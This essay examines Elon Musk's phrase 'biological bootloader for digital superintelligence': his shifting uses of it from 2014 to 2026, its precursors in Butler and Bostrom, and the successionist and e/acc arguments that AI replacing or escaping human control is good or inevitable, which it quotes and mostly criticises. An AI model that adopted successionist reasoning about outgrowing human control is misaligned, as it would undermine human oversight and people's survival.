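# Humanity as a "biological bootloader for digital superintelligence": Elon Musk's phrase and the arguments over it

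## The 2014 tweet and what the metaphor claims

"Biological bootloader for digital superintelligence" is Elon Musk's phrase for the role humanity may turn out to have played in history. A bootloader is the small program that runs when a computer starts; it loads the operating system and hands control to it. In the metaphor, humans are the bootloader, and they load a machine mind far more capable than their own. Musk, the entrepreneur behind Tesla and SpaceX, posted the idea on Twitter in August 2014 as something he feared. He has repeated it ever since, and in October 2026 he used it to describe a success. Others have drawn two conclusions from it: that replacement by machines would be good, and that nobody can prevent it. Whether either follows depends on which claims a person accepts along with the phrase.

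Musk's original wording was more guarded than the later slogan. "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence," he wrote on 3 August 2014. "Unfortunately, that is increasingly probable." Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, reproduced this post and a companion post recommending *Superintelligence*, a new book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the companion post, Musk wrote that people needed to be "super careful with AI" because it was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bostrom's book is about what could happen once machines outthink people, and how badly it could go if their goals differ from human ones. Musk was already worried about this. In June he had told CNBC that he had invested in two AI companies, DeepMind and Vicarious, to keep an eye on the technology and not for the return, as IBTimes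 reported in *Elon Musk*.

Much of the coverage focused on the nuclear comparison. Newcomb's ABC News report, *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014), omitted the boot loader. Journalists who quoted it interpreted it differently. The Independent, in *Elon Musk says artificial intelligence is 'more dangerous than nukes'*, counted it among Musk's "gloomier predictions". ExtremeTech, in *Elon Musk* (2014), took it to mean that once the AI was running, humans would be superfluous and "quickly erased". Scripps News, in *Why Elon Musk Is Comparing Artificial Intelligence To Nukes*, treated it as a comment on the merger of humans and machines, and asked whether Musk was too fatalistic. The blog kottke.org, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called it a "succinct summary of Bostrom's argument".

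Each of these readings adds something to the tweet or leaves out part of the book. Musk mentioned neither erasure nor merger. Bostrom argued that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if nobody plans carefully beforehand, a condition included in the summary quoted by the same kottke.org post.

### What gets loaded, and how loading works

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. The definition in Bostrom's 2014 book is similar. A program that beats everybody only at chess or only at mathematics does not qualify. Bostrom also ruled out companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and at some tasks, such as holding a conversation, they do much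 worse than a single person.

Under the 1998 definition, a superintelligence could be a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it may or may not be conscious. Musk's word "digital" rules out brain tissue but doesn't specify whether the superintelligence would be conscious. There are reasons to expect the digital kind to become the most capable. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as the later book, pointed out that an artificial neuron can work a million times faster than a biological one, and that a copied machine mind would start with everything its predecessors had learned.

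The other half of the metaphor comes from how a computer starts. When the computer is switched on, its working memory holds no program, so the processor first runs firmware, a program stored permanently in a chip on the main circuit board. The firmware prepares the hardware, finds the bootloader on a disk, copies it into memory and runs it. The bootloader then loads the core of the operating system into memory, passes it some information about the machine and jumps to its first instruction. The operating system now controls the computer and can reuse the memory that the bootloader occupied. The bootloader is no longer active, though it is not necessarily deleted, as Arena's *The Silicon Man*, an essay on Musk's phrase, points out.

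Bootloaders were traditionally tiny because the firmware on older PCs read only the first 512 bytes of the disk, about a short paragraph of text. A program that size could do little except load a larger one.

### Five claims in one phrase

A person who calls humanity a bootloader may be claiming any of the following, or all of them.

| Claim | What it amounts to | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
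| Necessity | Machine minds could not have arisen without a biological species to build them | A route from lifeless matter to computers with no living thing along the way |
| Smallness | Humans are about the least capable beings that could have started the process | A clearly less capable species that could have done the same |
| Handover | Once superintelligence is running, control of the future passes to it | Humans keeping control, or a lasting share of it |
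| Purpose | Starting superintelligence is what humans exist for | Humans existing for some other reason, or for none |
| Automatism | The sequence runs to its end unless something interrupts it | Each stage needing a fresh decision that people could well make differently |

Necessity, the claim that biology had to come first, is the easiest of the five to accept, since every existing computer goes back to human engineers. But it is a claim about the past, and someone can accept it and reject the other four. Steam engines needed blacksmiths, but it does not follow that blacksmiths were the simplest craftsmen who could have done the job, that engines went on to govern them, or that blacksmiths existed for the sake of engines.

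One of those four claims can also be true while another is false. People might deliberately hand over control after a long debate, so the handover would not be automatic. Or the process might be unstoppable but produce a machine that remains a tool, with no handover.

Musk's two sentences commit him to much less than the whole set of claims. Hoping that humans are *not just* the bootloader allows that they may well be the bootloader among other things. Musk feared that this would be their only role. The word "hope" shows that he considered the matter unsettled and the outcome unwelcome, so he was hardly endorsing it as humanity's purpose. "Increasingly probable" means that the probability is rising, not that it is high. An outcome whose chance rises from one in fifty to one in twenty is increasingly probable but still unlikely.

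That leaves a forecast that humans are increasingly likely to have served only to start something that then takes over. Musk fears the handover. He assumes that humans are needed to start the process, and his "just" implies at most that their part in it is small. The idea that the process runs automatically fits poorly with his companion post, because telling people to be super careful would be pointless if care made no difference.

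The idea that creating superintelligence is humanity's purpose comes largely from later readers of the tweet. The essay in Arena says that if Musk is right, bringing superintelligence into existence is humanity's "primary purpose as a species" and the reason humans exist at all. That claim goes well beyond Musk's sentence, which begins with "hope", and it needs support from outside the tweet.

### How far the analogy holds

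Bootloaders have a purpose because programmers write them to start a particular kind of system. The comparison fails for anyone who does not believe that humanity had a designer, since evolution did not produce humans for a purpose. Someone who does believe in a designer would still need a reason to think the designer wanted humans to build computers.

The comparison also overlooks that people who build AI write the system as well as start it. A bootloader copies an operating system that is already finished and contributes no code to it. The builders of today's leading models train them on trillions of words and fragments of words, most of which humans wrote, and Arena uses this fact to argue that the models are not simply alien minds. Bostrom wrote in 2009 that humanity's future might depend on the initial conditions people create, above all the goals they build into a "seed AI", an early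 system able to improve itself. Describing humans as mere loaders therefore understates their influence over the result and their responsibility for it.

The metaphor fits the seed AI better if the bootloader has stages. In many bootloaders, a very small program loads a bigger one, which then loads the operating system. On Bostrom's account, people might build only the seed, which would then design its own successors. Their direct influence would end earlier than the simple metaphor implies, so what they put into the seed would matter more.

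A computer keeps its bootloader because it needs it for every start, so ExtremeTech's "quickly erased" has no basis in how computers work. This offers people little reassurance, however, because a superintelligence that could repair and restart itself would not need them for that purpose.

A bootloader also follows its instructions without choosing, whereas people can argue about whether to go on, and can stop. But even ordinary computers do not always load what is on the disk. Most modern PCs have a feature called secure boot. The firmware stores cryptographic keys for the software publishers that the machine's maker or owner trusts. A publisher signs its software with a private key, and the firmware checks the bootloader's signature before running it. The bootloader usually checks the operating system the same way. If the signature is missing, or the file has changed since the publisher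 signed it, loading stops.

So a program is still a bootloader in the full sense if it loads only software with a valid signature. Anyone who wants a more hopeful version of Musk's metaphor could describe humanity as a bootloader that checks first. But people write the rule for the check and pick the keys, so the choice is still made outside the bootloader. A valid signature also shows only who issued a program and that nobody has tampered with it, and such a program can still behave terribly. The check has to come before the handover, because the bootloader is no longer running afterwards. The equivalent for superintelligence would be a safety test that people could carry out and trust before switching it on, and nobody has one.

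### Older versions of the idea

The idea that humans are building their own replacements is at least 150 years older than the tweet. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius". Butler, writing less than four years after *On the Origin of Species*, treated machines as a new kingdom of life that had developed from the lever as animals had from simpler forms. He asked what sort of creature would succeed man as the ruling power on earth, and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He argued that people were giving machines more self-regulating power every day, that this power would do for machines what intellect had done for humans, and that the outcome was "simply a question of time".

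Butler described both handover and automatism, in stronger form than anything Musk wrote in 2014. But he expected humans to live on as the machines' domestic animals, on the whole kindly treated, because machines would go on needing people to feed them, repair them and produce their young. His humans never finish their work, so they are not really bootloaders. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, the servitude had already begun.

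Two years later, Butler took the other side in "Lucubratio Ebria", a piece for the same newspaper, reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*. He wrote that it was a mistake to follow "a previous correspondent", who was Butler himself, in treating machines as separate beings that would triumph over mankind. He thought machines were better seen as extra limbs, a view that leaves no successors for control to pass to. He counted an umbrella, a pocket-book and a railway train as additions to the human body, and called man a "vertebrate machinate mammal" who developed by inventing more of them.

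The idea that humanity is a minimal program has a precedent in the book Musk was recommending. Bostrom suggested there that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", a line reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom's*. He thought humans fill that niche because they got there first, not because they are best adapted to it. This is close to describing a program that can do just enough to start a larger one. But Bostrom was writing about starting a civilisation, not a superintelligence, and the remark belongs to a discussion of genetic enhancement. He was arguing that biological minds have a great deal of room to improve, which fits poorly with the image of a loader about to finish its job.

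"Boot" is short for "bootstrap", from the old joke about lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps. The philosopher David Pearce had already used the longer word in *The Biointelligence Explosion* for humans who would make themselves superintelligent by rewriting their own genes. In Musk's metaphor, humans instead start up a digital superintelligence separate from themselves.

It is uncertain whether Musk came up with the bootloader comparison himself. The journalists who quoted it in August 2014 credited nobody else, but they did not look into its origin, and any programmer who had read about superintelligence could have thought of it.

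## How Musk's use of the phrase changed, 2014 to 2026

In 2014 Musk hoped that humans were more than a bootloader. By 2018 he was saying that they more or less were one, and in October 2026 he wrote about what success would mean for a bootloader. His tone grew more accepting over those years, but not steadily. In December 2026, two months after his warmest use of the phrase, he insisted that humans should stay.

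| Date | Setting | Wording or substance | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | Twitter post | "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader" | Fear |
| September 2018 | Joe Rogan's podcast | "it feels like we are the biological bootloader for AI" | Resigned description |
| August 2019 | Debate with Jack Ma in Shanghai | Silicon circuits could not evolve unless biology came first | Neutral explanation |
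| April 2025 | Post on X, formerly Twitter | "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader" | Description |
| February 2026 | Interview with Dwarkesh Patel | Humans may fall below 1% of all intelligence but should be "along for the ride" | Acceptance of lost control, with a wish for survival |
| October 2026 | Post on X | Superintelligence reaching the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" | Approval |
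| December 2026 | Interview with Tablet magazine | Humans should not bow out | Hope for human survival under friendly AI |

### Resignation in 2018, explanation in 2019

Podcast host Joe Rogan interviewed Musk on 7 September 2018. In The Singju Post's transcript, Rogan wondered whether people's appetite for new gadgets is an instinct, and whether their job is to feed technology as ants build an anthill. Musk replied "Yes", recalled his earlier comment and said "it feels like we are the biological bootloader for AI". He added that people were building steadily greater intelligence and would eventually make up "a very small percentage" of the total. organism.earth's *All quotes from Elon Musk's* has a shorter version that sounds more certain because it omits "it feels like": "We are the biological bootloader for AI, effectively."

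That "Yes" is as close as Musk came in the conversation to calling AI humanity's purpose. It is weak evidence, because he was agreeing with a long, loose speech about consumerism.

Earlier in the interview, Musk had said that AI worried him less than it used to, "mostly due to taking more of a fatalistic attitude". He said he had spent years urging people to slow AI down and regulate it, and nobody had listened. TimesLIVE's *Don't blame the dagga* (2018) noted that he had taken the warning to Barack Obama in person. Musk also thought regulation would come too late, because rules normally arrive years after a technology has killed people and caused an outcry. Carmakers, he said, had fought off seat-belt rules for more than a decade, and there would not be that much time to regulate dangerous AI.

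Musk's fatalism came partly from politics, and was more about whether people could control AI than about how it would turn out. He told Rogan that AI "could be terrible and it could be great", but that "we will not control it". He expected the more immediate danger to come from people using AI against each other.

In Musk's best case, humans would merge with AI. "If you can't beat it, join it," he said. His brain-implant company, Neuralink, was meant to supply the connection, because typing with thumbs is far too slow for exchanging thoughts with a machine. He pictured AI as a third layer of the mind, on top of the limbic system, which handles emotions and basic drives, and the cortex, which does most of the thinking. He said the cortex spends most of its computing power trying to keep the limbic system happy.

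This example is awkward for Musk, who is sure that humans will not control a greater intelligence, because by his account a simple system in every human brain directs a much more intelligent one. But those two systems evolved together and cannot be separated, whereas an AI could presumably function without its human. That may be why he wanted such a close connection between humans and AI.

Musk was still arguing later that year. In an interview for "Axios on HBO", summarised in Axios's *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*, he complained that people cared more about name-calling than about "whether AI will destroy humanity". He called this insane and said he was "still pro-humanity".

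Musk debated Jack Ma, the co-founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, at an AI conference in Shanghai on 29 August 2019 (BSS/AFP 2019). Ma saw no threat to humanity from AI, and Musk called that "famous last words". Musk explained the bootloader in engineering terms, saying that silicon circuits could not have evolved by themselves, so biology had to come first.

That is a reasonable argument for necessity. Natural selection works on things that copy themselves with small variations, and circuits don't get copied until somebody builds a factory. But Ma could have accepted the whole argument and still thought AI was harmless.

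### From "increasingly probable" to "less than 1%"

On 2 April 2025 Musk wrote that "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader", in a post quoted in Literary Hub's *Elon Musk Just Doesn't Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks* (2025). In 2014 he had called the idea "increasingly probable", which allowed that it might be false, but now he wrote as if it were a fact becoming clear. This time he expressed neither hope nor dread.

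His position had changed in the meantime. In 2023 he had signed a public call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems and had founded an AI company, xAI. The flatter wording did not mean he had stopped worrying. *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reported that he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10% to 20% five months before the post, while he was raising billions of dollars for xAI.

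In February 2026 Musk put a figure on the "very small percentage" he had mentioned to Rogan, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that if AI kept growing as it was, human intelligence would at some point be less than 1% of all intelligence. He said he could hardly imagine humans staying in charge of something so much smarter than them. But he described himself as pro-human and said he wanted to make sure humans were "along for the ride".

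Musk's 1% figure is a rough, conditional forecast. It implies that AI will have about a hundred times the intelligence of all humans combined, but there is no agreed way to add up intelligence. A share of the total also doesn't determine who is in charge, as his own example of the cortex shows. "Along for the ride" is the more telling part of his answer, because it implies that humans will reach the destination but won't be in control.

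Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, judged Musk to be not quite a successionist, meaning someone who thinks it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. The interview supports this judgment. Musk wanted humans to survive, which a successionist would have no need to insist on. But he also said it would be good for intelligence to spread into the future, *ideally* with human intelligence included. By saying "ideally", he expressed a strong preference for human survival, whereas a firm opponent of succession would make it a condition.

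Musk's wider philosophy has similar implications. Rogelberg (2026), in *Elon Musk makes the case for why his $2.2 trillion tech empire*, described Musk's businesses as resting on the idea that humans may be the only intelligent life in the universe. If so, human extinction with no successor would leave the universe without intelligence, which is a strong reason to spread beyond Earth. But it is not a reason to prefer humans to machines, because a machine civilisation would preserve intelligence just as well.

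### A success in October, a backstop in December

In early October 2026 Musk posted that superintelligence spreading to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) said the post recast his old warning, and that he was still pointing to the risks of AI.

In programming, a success condition is the test a program has to meet to count as having done its job. A bootloader meets it once the operating system is running, whatever happens to the bootloader next. Musk's phrase can be read as a dry remark that if humans are only a bootloader, this is about the best result they could hope for. But "great" still expresses approval, and nothing in the phrase refers to human survival, whereas in 2014 Musk treated being only a bootloader as something to fear.

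Tablet, an American Jewish magazine, released an hour-long interview with Musk on 1 December, the first in a series on faith and technology called "God Coded". English-language coverage such as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says 'Good Chance' Humans Are Made in God's Image* (2026) focused on religion and on his remark that humans are the gods of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. The interviewer also raised the bootloader idea, asking whether it would be a tragedy or a law of nature if humans were only the start-up code. That exchange appears in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of extracts from the interview.

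Musk first answered that, on present trends, digital intelligence would exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, and even trillions of humans could not keep up. He said that turning a small part of the sun's energy into computing power would produce a quadrillion times the intelligence of all human brains. At a factor of one million, the human share of total intelligence would be about 0.0001%, one ten-thousandth of the 1% he had mentioned to Patel.

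He did not think humans should bow out, however, because nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is, whereas humans are hardy and well adapted to Earth. He thought they should remain as digital intelligence's last safety backstop. This argument treats humans as a bootloader kept in case the machines need restarting. It is a reason to keep humans only until the machines can restart themselves, and even until then it would justify keeping only some of the eight billion.

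Musk said he most liked the future in the Culture novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks. Vast AIs called Minds run nearly everything in the Culture, while its people live long, comfortable lives without having to work. In Musk's version, the AIs are friendly guardians who help humans to flourish and multiply. Banks's Minds don't need humans, even as a backstop, and look after them because they want to. Musk had given two different reasons why humans might survive, and the one he found more attractive depends entirely on what the AIs value.

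He told Tablet that, to influence that, people should defend freedom of action, thought and speech, and then find a way to instil those values in AI. He recalled a proposal from an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico that an AI's goal should be to maximise humanity's freedom of action. This is control through the starting conditions, much as Bostrom had described it. In an October interview, which Huxiu also translated, Musk had told his biographer Walter Isaacson that lasting human control was not feasible.

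### Changed values or lower expectations

Musk may have changed his mind about what is good. In 2014 he dreaded the idea of humanity as a bootloader, but in 2026 he called a version of that role a great success. In the Patel interview, he also valued the spread of intelligence even apart from humans.

His other statements make a complete conversion unlikely. He was "still pro-humanity" in 2018, wanted humans along for the ride in February 2026 and rejected their exit in December. He has also predicted that a far-sighted AI would care about "increasing the birth rate and extending humanity to the stars", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Wants to Turn AI Into a Cosmic Religion*. Such an AI would aim, in his words, for the greatest future "neurotransmitter tonnage". The unit is peculiar but revealing. Neurotransmitters are the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, so digital minds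 would add nothing to the tonnage. (Whales would add a good deal.)

Alternatively, Musk may have kept wanting humans to survive but lowered his estimate of how much control they would have. This explains well the change between 2014, when he was still telling people to be careful, and 2018, when he was certain that control would be lost. It explains much less of what came afterwards, because he already believed "we will not control it" and his estimate could hardly go lower.

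The best outcome Musk held out did change after 2018. With Rogan, it was a merge in which humans become part of the superintelligence. With Patel, humans were passengers, and with Tablet they were under the care of guardians, while improvements to the human brain came up only in passing. He seems to want much the same thing as before but to be settling for less of it. The October post is the strongest evidence against this interpretation, but it is a single wry line, whereas the December answer was a longer reply to a direct question. Mowshowitz's "not quite" still seems right, because someone who keeps accepting worse terms can end up close to successionism without choosing it.

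Musk also has a financial interest in how people see all this. Neuralink was founded to pursue the merge. He spent much of the Patel interview arguing for data centres in orbit, which SpaceX would launch, and superintelligence would almost certainly need rockets to reach the stars. In *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (August 2026), Landymore could make no sense of Musk's explanation of why his company had to build powerful AI before others did.

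Musk voiced his fatalism five years before he founded xAI, so his stake in the company cannot have produced it. His stake in Neuralink could have, because in 2018 he was already presenting Neuralink as the best way to live with an AI that nobody would control. Owning an AI company may later have made the fatalism easier to keep, since someone who believes that nobody can stop AI has no reason to stop building it. Alarm can also be good for business, because a 10% to 20% chance of disaster is an argument for funding whichever developer promises to be careful. Since both fearing AI and welcoming it can serve his companies, what he would give up for safety is better evidence of his priorities than what he says about AI. Mowshowitz's article on the Patel interview also covered the current discussions about safety at xAI, "or the lack thereof".

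## From warning to welcome: successionism and effective accelerationism

Musk has often described a quarrel with Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, over whether it would matter if AI replaced humanity. In April 2026 he described it under oath in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he helped found, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Fortune (2026) dated the quarrel to 2015, when Page predicted that AI would bring utopia and Musk thought he was ignoring the risks. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk testified that he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be fine so long as AI survived. Musk called that insane, and Page called him a "speciesist".

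Speciesism means favouring a being because of its species. Philosophers had mainly used the word for how humans treat animals, and in Musk's account Page extended it to machines. Musk told the court that OpenAI exists only because of that insult, so the story helps his case. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) noted that he also argued for keeping AI away from anyone trying to make money from it, and later acknowledged that his own AI company was for-profit.

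The philosopher Émile Torres attributes a milder view to Page in Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*. On this view, digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and the outcome will almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. Someone could believe that and still expect humans to survive.

### Who inherits the future, and how fast

Successionism, the view that Musk attributes to Page, accepts or even welcomes the replacement of humanity by AI. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that advocates developing technology, especially AI, as fast as possible. It differs from successionism in that it concerns the speed of development rather than who should inherit the future.

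Some people hold one view without the other. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has named e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", but he promises in his manifesto that humans will always be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for two decades, accepts succession in principle but strongly opposes e/acc. He has said he would accept the sacrifice of humanity if it were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun. However, he doesn't think people face that choice now, and he opposes building such machines in the near future.

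The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces e/acc to a May 2022 online post by "Beff Jezos", the pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The movement soon attracted wealthy and influential admirers, including Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, who put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company.

### Altman's choice: bootloader or merge

Altman used Musk's phrase five years before e/acc existed. In *The Merge* (2017), he guessed that humans could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a branch of the evolutionary tree, or work out how to merge with machines. He thought the merge had already begun, because people follow prompts from their phones, social media feeds determine how they feel, and no one person understands the algorithms behind these systems.

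Altman argues that two species will clash if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so it would be better to merge into one team whose members care about each other. He treats being the bootloader as the bad outcome, as Musk did in his 2014 tweet. But Altman counts very different things as a merge, from electrodes in the brain to becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". Close friends are still two parties, so friendship with a chatbot would not remove the conflict he was worried about. That would take a much tighter connection, which engineers are only starting to develop. In January 2026 OpenAI announced in *Investing in Merge Labs* that it was backing a company working on brain-computer interfaces.

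Even a complete merge might not count as survival. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that it would also mean the end of humanity, and The Nation (2026) cites Altman's essay as evidence that he did not expect humans to keep their current form for long. Whether that would be a loss depends on what people want to preserve. Ordinary human bodies and lives would be lost with or without a merge. Memories and attachments might survive one, but the human part might have little control if the machine part did nearly all the thinking. Altman also left out the option of not building a rival, because he thought the process "probably cannot be stopped".

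### Davis's case for being a bootloader

Ginevra Davis went further than Altman in her March 2026 essay in Arena, arguing that being a bootloader could be the meaning of human life. She imagined aliens arriving in 10,000 years to find no humans, only a superintelligence going about its business, and asked whether human life would have been meaningful.

Davis starts from natural purposes, which she thinks a thing can have without a designer. A thing's purpose is what it was "made for" and what it in fact contributes. A finch's curved beak is for cracking nuts, because such beaks exist due to the need to crack nuts and finches mostly use them for that. On her account, humans exist because evolution needed a go-between. Digital minds could copy and rewrite themselves far more easily than carbon-based ones, but biology had to come first, as Musk had told Jack Ma. She also holds that building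 superintelligence will affect the universe more than anything else humans do, and concludes that it is humanity's purpose in both senses.

The comparison with the beak doesn't work. Finches have those beaks today because finches with better beaks cracked more nuts and left more chicks. Superintelligence has never existed, so building one cannot have helped our ancestors have more children. Davis gets around this by imagining an "evolution fairy" who wants a superintelligence and starts with carbon to get it. But natural selection cannot work toward something that does not exist yet. And even if biology had to come before computers, that would not explain why there are humans.

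That leaves contribution, which is not enough by itself. More than two billion years ago, cyanobacteria added oxygen to the air, which probably killed many other microbes and eventually made animals possible. This was their largest effect on the planet. But the oxygen was a waste product, and few people would say that cyanobacteria existed for the sake of animals.

Davis accepts that having a purpose is not enough to satisfy anyone. She borrows a case from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which humans learn that aliens bred them for food. This would explain why humans exist and what they are for, but hardly anyone would embrace it as the meaning of life. The sensible response would be to get away from the aliens. The aliens intended this purpose, whereas evolution gives nobody an intended one, but the humans would still have no reason to fulfil it.

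She therefore adds three requirements. A meaning of life must be cosmic in scale, touch ordinary people's lives and be good. Superintelligence easily passes the first, since even people who expect it to kill everyone think it would spread through the universe. For the second, Davis argues that nearly everyone who has posted online leaves a small impression in the AI models trained on their words. (The aliens' dinner could say something similar.)

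Davis calls the third requirement, goodness, the most tenuous. She argues that being made of carbon gives humans no special access to moral truth. If some things really are good, a much smarter mind should be able to find out which, and if nothing is, a superintelligence could not destroy anything of value.

Both halves are open to dispute. A mind can know what is good without wanting it, just as a swindler can know that fraud is wrong and still commit it. Davis herself recounts that Yudkowsky, at 17, expected a superintelligence to discover what was right and want to bring it about, and that he later abandoned the idea. The other half overlooks the possibility that things matter because they matter to somebody. A friendship can be valuable to two friends without any cosmic standard, and that value is lost if they are killed.

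The case for building a superintelligence depends on whether it would be good, not on whether humans exist to build it. If it would be good, that is a reason to build it whatever humanity's purpose is, and if it wouldn't, having that purpose is no reason to build it, as the alien case shows. Davis admits that she doesn't know what will happen and calls creating superintelligence a bet, like the one immigrants made when they came to Ellis Island for their children's sake. But those immigrants were betting with their own families' futures, while the builders of a superintelligence would be betting with everyone's.

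### What physics favours

E/acc's founders looked for a direction in physics rather than in purpose. Beff's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022) starts from dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's theory that when energy flows through matter, the matter can settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing energy and giving it off as heat. Beff concluded that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and converts it into entropy (roughly, disorder). In this account, life does this by replicating, intelligence finds new sources of energy, and competing companies do the same on a larger scale. Beff therefore argued that people should speed the process up and follow the "will of the universe".

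The word "exponentially" reflects a result in statistical physics, the Crooks fluctuation theorem, which compares a process with the same process run backwards:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the entropy the process produces and k is Boltzmann's constant, a very small fixed number. A process that produces a lot of entropy is therefore overwhelmingly unlikely to run in reverse, which is why eggs break and don't unbreak. But the formula compares a process only with its own reverse, so it doesn't imply that the future that produces more entropy is more likely than one that produces less. England did extend the mathematics to compare different outcomes, but their relative likelihood also depends on other things, such as how easily matter can get from one arrangement to another. Even this extended result is a very long way from showing which future is likely for civilisation.

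Even if the physics were right, an outcome that physics makes more likely need not be good. A reader who commented below Beff's text imagined a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that she should die and return her nutrients to the soil. A wildfire also turns free energy into heat much faster than a living forest does, but that doesn't make the fire better. And regulators and start-ups both obey the laws of thermodynamics, so if regulators slow AI down, that outcome will be consistent with physics too.

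Beff could avoid the objection by saying outright that more intelligence and consciousness would be good. But his case would then rest on that value judgement, and the physics would at most help to show how to act on it. He would also need the machines to be conscious. He answers that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out in evolution to conscious ones, but he gives no evidence for this.

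The text is openly successionist in places. It declares "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and Beff counts himself among the movement's post-humanists, who think intelligence must move into non-biological forms to reach the stars. But he attributes this view only to "parts of e/acc". One supporter, Pandey, told The Independent that machines replacing biological humans would be evolution rather than "extinction". It could well be both, since most species that ever evolved are now extinct.

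Verdon sounded friendlier to biology when he replied to Musk's "success condition" post of October 2026 and expressed optimism about the "biological substrate". This is compatible with his earlier text, because someone can expect biology to do well without thinking its survival matters for its own sake.

Few e/acc writers seem to use the bootloader phrase. Beff's text doesn't use it, but critics have used it against the movement. *Make Yourself Human Again* (Palladium, 2023), for example, says that accelerationists take part only "as a disposable bootloader".

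### Valuable to whom?

Torres reads Musk's April 2025 post as eschatology, a doctrine about the end of the world. On this reading, humanity is a transitional species whose purpose is to give rise to AI, which will then colonise the universe. Torres distinguishes the descriptive claim that digital beings *will* replace biological ones from the normative claim that they *should*. Musk's post makes only the descriptive claim, but Torres, a fierce critic of the idea, reads a purpose into the post, as Davis does.

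Other people do make the normative claim. Torres quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who wants people to embrace succession and prepare for it, and Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who wants to build a "Worthy Successor" to humanity. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier says he often meets people who think humans should be a "disposable temporary container for the birth of AI", which is the same idea as the bootloader. Torres also asserts that almost everyone in Silicon Valley thinks a digital future is inevitable, but a few quotations are not enough evidence for that.

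Successionism has reached some influential people, but even Faggella, who promotes it, thinks it is rare. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium he organised in New York in September 2025, with people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in the audience. A researcher at a major AI company told Samuel that humanity need not survive, because the human spirit would live on in AI that had learned from human writing. When a former congressman argued that AI should remain a tool, Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

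Samuel objects that value is always value *to someone*. When successionists say that a more valuable species should replace humanity, she asks to whom it would be more valuable, and answers that "we're valuable to us". This is a good reply to anyone who claims to judge from the universe's point of view. But a conscious machine would also be someone, and its life could be valuable to it.

Successionists also reply that preferring humans as such is arbitrary. Faggella mocked the idea of tying morality forever to "23 chromosomes" (humans have 23 pairs), and Sutton asks why anyone would want to keep greater beings subservient. If a machine could suffer and enjoy itself as much as a person, what it is made of would seem no more relevant than skin colour.

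That is a strong argument for taking such a machine's interests seriously, but a weak one for replacement. Campaigners against racism and cruelty to animals wanted to protect more beings, not to replace those already protected. If a machine's life counts as much as a human's, the machine still has no priority over the human. To justify replacement, successionists also need to claim that greater beings have a greater right to exist or to rule. People don't accept this among themselves, since they don't think being cleverer than a neighbour entitles someone to the neighbour's house.

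A slow succession is harder to object to. Humans might dwindle over centuries because they preferred the company of machines to having children, without anyone taking anything from them. Samuel concedes that humans will not stay the same for a million years, and that classical humanism offers no good way to decide which changes to welcome.

Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, offers a simpler defence. He argues that only beings with a biological nervous system can feel, so only they can understand right and wrong well enough to lead. If he is right, a future with only machines would contain nobody for whom anything could be good. But he asserts that no machine could ever feel without showing it, and his argument fails if one can.

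### Why the idea might appeal to AI builders

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit has tried to explain why successionism spreads. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, treats ideas as things that compete for people's minds, and argues that some do well because they relieve a conflict between a person's other beliefs. He lists five sources of strain around AI:

- People who build AI mostly know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, and want to think of themselves as good.
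- It is sad to expect that machines will make human achievements obsolete.
- The possibility of extinction is dreadful to think about.
- People want to be on the winning side of history.
- Technology has generally made life better, which is hard to square with the idea that the next technology could end it.

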